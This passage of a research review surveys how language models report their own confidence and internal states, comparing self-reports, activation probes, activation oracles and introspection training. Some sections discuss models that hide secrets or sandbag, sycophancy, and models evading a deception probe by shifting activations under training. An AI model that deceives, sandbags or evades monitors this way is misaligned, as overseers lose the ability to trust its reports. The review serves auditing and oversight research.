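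Guo and colleagues then used more realistic training material. With the hint explanations, they mixed in either real chatbot conversations or replies rewritten to be warm and empathetic. Training on such warm replies tends to make models more sycophantic. With the refusal explanations, they mixed in either general web text or direct refusals of harmful requests. Behavior shifted in all four cases, and each time the explanations fit the new behavior better than the original behavior. Each model also explained its new behavior better than a model trained without the added material did. This suggests that a developer could use self-reports to notice side effects of training without collecting new labels.

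However, the added training ran alongside the explanation training, not after it. The model practiced explanations throughout, and the penalty kept its answers on the original task close to where they began. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on its own documents would use neither the explanation training nor the penalty. An introspection adapter, as used by Shenoy and colleagues, avoids this particular problem because an auditor can apply it after the fine-tuning.

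Few experiments have taught a model to report on itself, fine-tuned it on something unrelated and then measured its reports again. Binder and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but its main result covers only short replies and a small amount of later training. Nobody has reported a comparable test for trained confessions or for models trained with a confidence reward. The limited evidence on confidence and refusals comes mostly from models that learned them in ordinary training.

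### Confidence and refusals after later training

Loss of calibration has been a known problem since GPT-4. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training with human feedback made the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models used in such training score confident replies higher. The confidence a model states in words can behave differently from these probabilities.

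More recent measurements show the same pattern for stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways, and each time the versions trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than the base models. The difference remained without the chat format, so the format wasn't the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

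Narrower fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) fine-tuned models on new tasks and then tested their stated confidence on TruthfulQA. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, compared with 9.1 points for a method that adjusts the learning rate.

Reinforcement learning for correct answers also makes confidence less informative. In Ma and colleagues' run on Qwen3-8B, confidence rose on average, but its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. This cut the standard deviation from about 8 percentage points to 3, leaving less room to distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

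*AbstentionBench* measured refusals after each stage of training for Tülu 3, whose developers released the intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly made the model better at declining questions it should not answer, although supervised fine-tuning made it worse at declining questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on math and on instructions that a program can check, undid some of the improvement.

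The same study compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced appropriate refusals by an average of 24%, including on math and science questions. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave the user a definite answer.

### Has the model lost the ability or stopped using it?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a model's admissions of ignorance. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B was much less likely to admit that it couldn't answer a question. Just 60 updates on suitable examples restored much of the lost behavior. A classifier that separated answerable from unanswerable questions using the original model's activations also still worked on the fine-tuned model.

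Such fast recovery suggests that the model did not have to relearn the skill from scratch. The classifier is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the unanswerable questions in this test rest on false premises. It may detect something odd about the question rather than what the model knows.

If the ability survives, a developer might protect it during later training. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on new facts and then asked them questions they had no way of answering. Before the fine-tuning, both models could decline such questions. The table shows how often people judged that the models properly admitted not knowing, with the range across three sets of new facts.

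| Method of teaching the new facts | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Mixing in questions the model can't answer | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

SEAT changes only a randomly chosen part of the weights. It also replaces the names in the new facts with invented ones and penalizes the model for answering these altered prompts differently from the original model. For example, if the model learns where one person was born, the penalty discourages it from inventing a birthplace for someone else. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model preserved behavior that the training labels didn't cover.

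Shi and colleagues got a much worse result from a method similar to mixing in questions the model can't answer, which looks like a good compromise in this table. They added a small number of "I don't know" examples while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. On three tests, the model refused unanswerable questions only 1 to 7 percentage points more often than answerable ones, compared with 14 to 23 points without the added examples. Its F1 scores for spotting unanswerable questions were all close to 67%, which is what a model would get by refusing everything if half the questions were unanswerable.

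The two studies measured different things. Shen and colleagues' score counts refusals only on questions the model should refuse, so it doesn't show whether the model has also started refusing questions it could answer. A developer who mixes self-assessment examples into later training therefore needs to test the model on both kinds of question afterwards.

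## Are activation probes a better source than trained self-reports?

After fine-tuning had made Llama-3.1-8B much less likely to respond that it couldn't answer a question, a classifier could still identify unanswerable questions from the model's activations. Researchers can therefore use such a classifier, called a probe, instead of a self-report. Probes usually predict whether a model's answer is right better than self-reports from a model that hasn't been trained to state its confidence. Their advantage over trained self-reports is smaller and less consistent.

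### How a probe works

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These are its activations, and in OLMo 3 32B each list has 5,120 of them. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses such a list to predict one fact about the model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form:

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

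Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ turns the result into a probability. Fitting the probe changes only w and b.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method. They asked models questions such as which country the city of Hungerford is in, and saved the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then graded the answers and averaged the activations separately for right and wrong ones:

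w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (4, 1) before right answers and (1, −3) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, −1). A new question that produces (4, 0) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7. The positive score means that the model's state looks more like its state before a right answer.

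Confidence training can use the same graded answers, but it changes the model's weights until the model outputs a suitable number. Training a probe doesn't change the weights, so it can't make the model's answers worse or cause its behavior to drift.

### Probes against stated confidence

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probes on trivia questions, then tested them on other subjects. The table shows AUROC averaged over their six models, where 0.5 is chance. The text classifier's only input is a numerical summary of the question made by a separate model, so it has no access to the activations.

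| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence, untrained | Text classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia (used for fitting) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The trivia result alone is weak evidence that the probe detects anything about the model, because a text classifier that could learn only which questions tend to be hard did slightly better. The results on cities and arithmetic are more convincing, because what the classifier had learned about trivia was much less useful there. No method worked well on GSM8K, perhaps because a model that has only read a word problem hasn't yet done the calculation. For some models, stated confidence did better than the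 probe. On simple arithmetic, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91 and its probe 0.84.

These models had no confidence training, so the table doesn't show whether a probe beats a trained self-report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* allows a fairer comparison, because its probes and fine-tuned model learned from the same 2,000 trivia questions. On new trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 before fine-tuning and 0.774 after. A probe on the untrained model's last layer scored 0.805, and one on a middle layer scored 0.837. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap to the probes, but it also made the model's answers less accurate.

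The same study reports 0.999 for sampling ten answers, but this score counts how many of the ten are correct, so computing it requires the answer key. The method therefore can't estimate confidence when the correct answer is unknown, which is when an estimate is needed.

Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their probe, a small neural network, read the last layer after the model had seen both the question and a proposed answer. It beat untrained methods on multiple-choice MMLU questions, but the fine-tuned adapter did better than the probe when the model had to answer the same questions without options. Even an adapter trained only on multiple-choice questions outperformed a probe trained on the open-ended ones. General-purpose summaries of the text, made by other models, did about as well as the probe. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement, since the last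 layer was not the best for Gemma or for most of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared probes with stated confidence and with how far ten sampled answers agreed in meaning, which can be measured without an answer key. The table covers 842 questions for which they had all three signals from untrained Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. Lower is better in both columns.

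| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.171 | 0.037 |
| Probe | 0.152 | 0.050 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.147 | 0.070 |

The models got 28% of these questions right, so predicting 28% every time would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, mainly because it stayed close to that average after the researchers rescaled it. Agreement among ten answers was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the probe came close without needing ten answers. The probe was also at a disadvantage because Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict disagreement among the answers, not whether an answer was right.

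They checked whether the probes were only reacting to the wording of the question. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, a classifier based on the question's words predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. At the best layer, the probe predicted disagreement better than the classifier in all 24.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes often, but not always, keep their advantage on new data. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts future events. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. On questions from Sky Sports, a source outside the training data, the errors were 0.064 for the probe and 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

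*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) fitted probes to models that grade other models' answers. On unfamiliar datasets, the probes mostly beat both stated confidence and repeated sampling, and they needed a tenth as many model calls as sampling. On RewardBench, though, several judges' stated confidence did better, because the judges were right so often that their overconfidence did little harm.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same subject, but did not transfer consistently from factual questions to math. Trained self-reports of confidence have much the same trouble with new kinds of task.

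A model's activations sometimes contain little information for a probe to find. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations from Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions predicted whether its answers would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59.

### Information the model doesn't report

When a probe is accurate but the model's self-reports are not, this suggests that the activations contain information that is missing from the reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers one explanation. The researchers fitted one probe to predict how often Qwen-2.5-7B would be right and another to predict its stated confidence. Both worked, but their weights were almost perpendicular (the cosine between them was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). Whatever makes this model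 more likely to be right therefore has little effect on how confident it says it is.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked the same gap between probe and self-report during pretraining. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked the model which one, with no clue in the text. They repeated this on versions of the model saved during pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model did so 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

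The experiment also shows why a successful probe is weak evidence that a model knows something. Before pretraining, when the weights were random, the probe located the sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its training labels. The model had learned nothing by then, but the vector still left a trace that the probe could learn to detect.

Very small adapters provide evidence that some of this information is easy to bring out in words. Shenoy and colleagues trained reduced versions of their introspection adapter on Qwen3-14B. The full version had rank 16 and acted on every layer. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of its performance. For an input x, a rank-1 adapter adds

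b(a · x)

to the output. The part in parentheses is a single number, calculated much as a linear probe would calculate it, and b is a fixed direction that the adapter adds in proportion to that number.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried adding the same vector to layer 20 of every altered copy of the model. This raised the rate of correct reports 2.38-fold. A vector that is the same for every copy can't contain a description of each one, so the descriptions must come from the copies. The rate was probably still low, because without an adapter it was below 10% in the comparison of model sizes. The one-layer adapters worked best in the early-to-middle layers. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that these adapters put the model into a reporting mode, which has to happen early enough for later layers to respond.

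Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared the ratings with readings from probes for the same states. Asking for a rating typically moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the last reply. Where ratings and readings were clearly related, the reading before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. A probe avoids this problem because it can be used without asking the model anything, though these models had not been trained to give such ratings.

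### Putting activations into words

A probe gives one number in answer to one question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take activations as input and answer any question about them in words. They run the model under study on a prompt, save its activations, and insert them into a second copy that has its own LoRA adapter. This copy, the oracle, receives a question with placeholder tokens where the activations go. At each placeholder, the insertion is

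h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation and v is the one from the model under study. The formula gives v the same length as h, so that activations of different sizes don't overwhelm the oracle.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about an instruction given to the model under study, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from, a task that needs no human labels.

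The oracles could then answer questions about fine-tuned models, although they had never trained on activations from one. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models following a hidden encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

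When a model is willing to answer, asking it can work far better than reading its activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned three openly available models on facts about invented people. Activation oracles, given only the activations from a person's name, answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, while the fine-tuned models answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. Oracles are most useful when a model conceals something, but even then, an auditing agent did better on AuditBench with an introspection adapter than with an oracle.

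Oracles are often wrong, and they give an answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text. The answer then reveals nothing that a reader of the conversation couldn't have worked out.

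### Training a model to notice inserted activations

Another approach still uses self-reports but checks them against a change researchers made to the model's activations. They compute a vector for a concept such as "trumpets", add it to the activations while the model processes unrelated text, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at such tasks, but even the best model succeeded only about 20% of the time.

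Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. Its success rate on concepts held out of training rose from 0.4% to 85%, and it raised no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. With only 60 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

A yes-or-no question can make such results misleading. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "yes" to everything, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. To keep this bias from raising scores, they asked models which of ten sentences contained the injection. Training raised accuracy, averaged over many layers and injection strengths, by much more in the smallest model than in the others.

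| Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Guessing would give 10%. The two larger models already scored 100% at their best settings before training, so training made them more reliable at other settings. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. On that task, where guessing would give 50%, Llama-1B's accuracy at its best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%. Its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is weak evidence of transfer because it ended close to chance.

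These experiments show that a model can report something about its activations that isn't in the text. They show much less about ordinary self-knowledge, because an injection is a large, artificial disturbance. In Rubin and colleagues' main test, the injection was four times the size of a typical activation, and it left a trace even in a randomly weighted network. No similar disturbance occurs when a model forms a mistaken belief or decides to defer to a user.

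The model may also detect only that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models often detected an injection but could not identify it, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced such reports to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position it names. This mechanism could be specialized for detecting anomalies and play no part when a model describes its preferences or abilities.

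Singh and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably distinguish injections from comparable changes to the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that changing the prompt also changes the activations, so a model might detect a real internal change and misidentify only its source.

### Choosing between them

A probe is the natural first choice for someone who wants to know whether to trust an answer and can read the model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 160 graded questions were enough for good results. Most of the computation went into running the six models to collect activations, which took about 160 GPU-hours in total. Each of Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about 24 to 72 GPU-hours. In use, a probe adds almost no computation, while sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much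 as sampling one.

Anyone can read a self-report, but most users of commercial models can't see the activations, so they can get probe results only if the developer runs the probe.

An auditor can't use a probe to search for a behavior that nobody has thought of, because fitting a probe takes labeled examples of when the behavior occurs and when it doesn't. An introspection adapter or an oracle can name such a behavior. Probes may also be no better than self-reports at describing a model's general tendencies, if the model never computes those tendencies in a single forward pass.

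False alarms are easier to control with a probe. An auditor can run it on models known to be harmless and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of them, although the rate may shift on unfamiliar data. The introspection adapter described deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that had no such behavior, and its reports are sentences with no score to adjust.

Neither source is safe to train against. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a deception probe gives a high score, the model could become more honest, or it could keep deceiving and shift its activations along w, which is only one direction among thousands. FAR.AI saw both honesty and evasion when it trained models against a lie detector. None of the comparisons between probes and stated confidence included this kind of training, so a probe that was accurate in them may become less accurate once its score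 is part of the reward. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping one measure out of training and using it only for testing.

### When combining them helps

Combining two estimates of confidence improves accuracy only if each is informative and they are wrong on different questions. Ghosh and colleagues found that models stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 answers, so stated confidence had little to add, even though it was almost uncorrelated with the other two signals (0.086 over all questions). A trained self-report, which varies more, would be better to combine with a probe.

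An auditor can also use self-reports and probes in sequence. With an introspection adapter, a model might report in answer to an open question that it gives bad advice about fire safety. The auditor can test for this directly and, if the report is true, use the test results to fit a probe that monitors for the behavior in deployment using little compute.

Access to the activations can also improve the training of self-reports. Suppose a model is trained to report how active a neuron is, and that neuron usually responds to city names. The model could score well by checking the text for cities and ignoring the neuron. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary supervised training leads to such shortcuts. The researchers instead changed the internal value and trained the model to report the changed value, so that the text alone no longer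 gave the right answer. Across eight models, this made reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

Researchers can also use a model's internals to check where a report comes from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* disabled layers and traced activations to see whether a model's reports about its preferences depended on the same parts of the network as its choices. In models that reported accurately, the preferences were represented in the same place as the apparent mechanism for reporting them. The method doesn't require knowing whether a report is true, so it might eventually help with claims that nobody can check against behavior. So far it has worked only on simple implanted preferences in one family of models. It can distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones as groups, but it can't show whether an individual model reports accurately.
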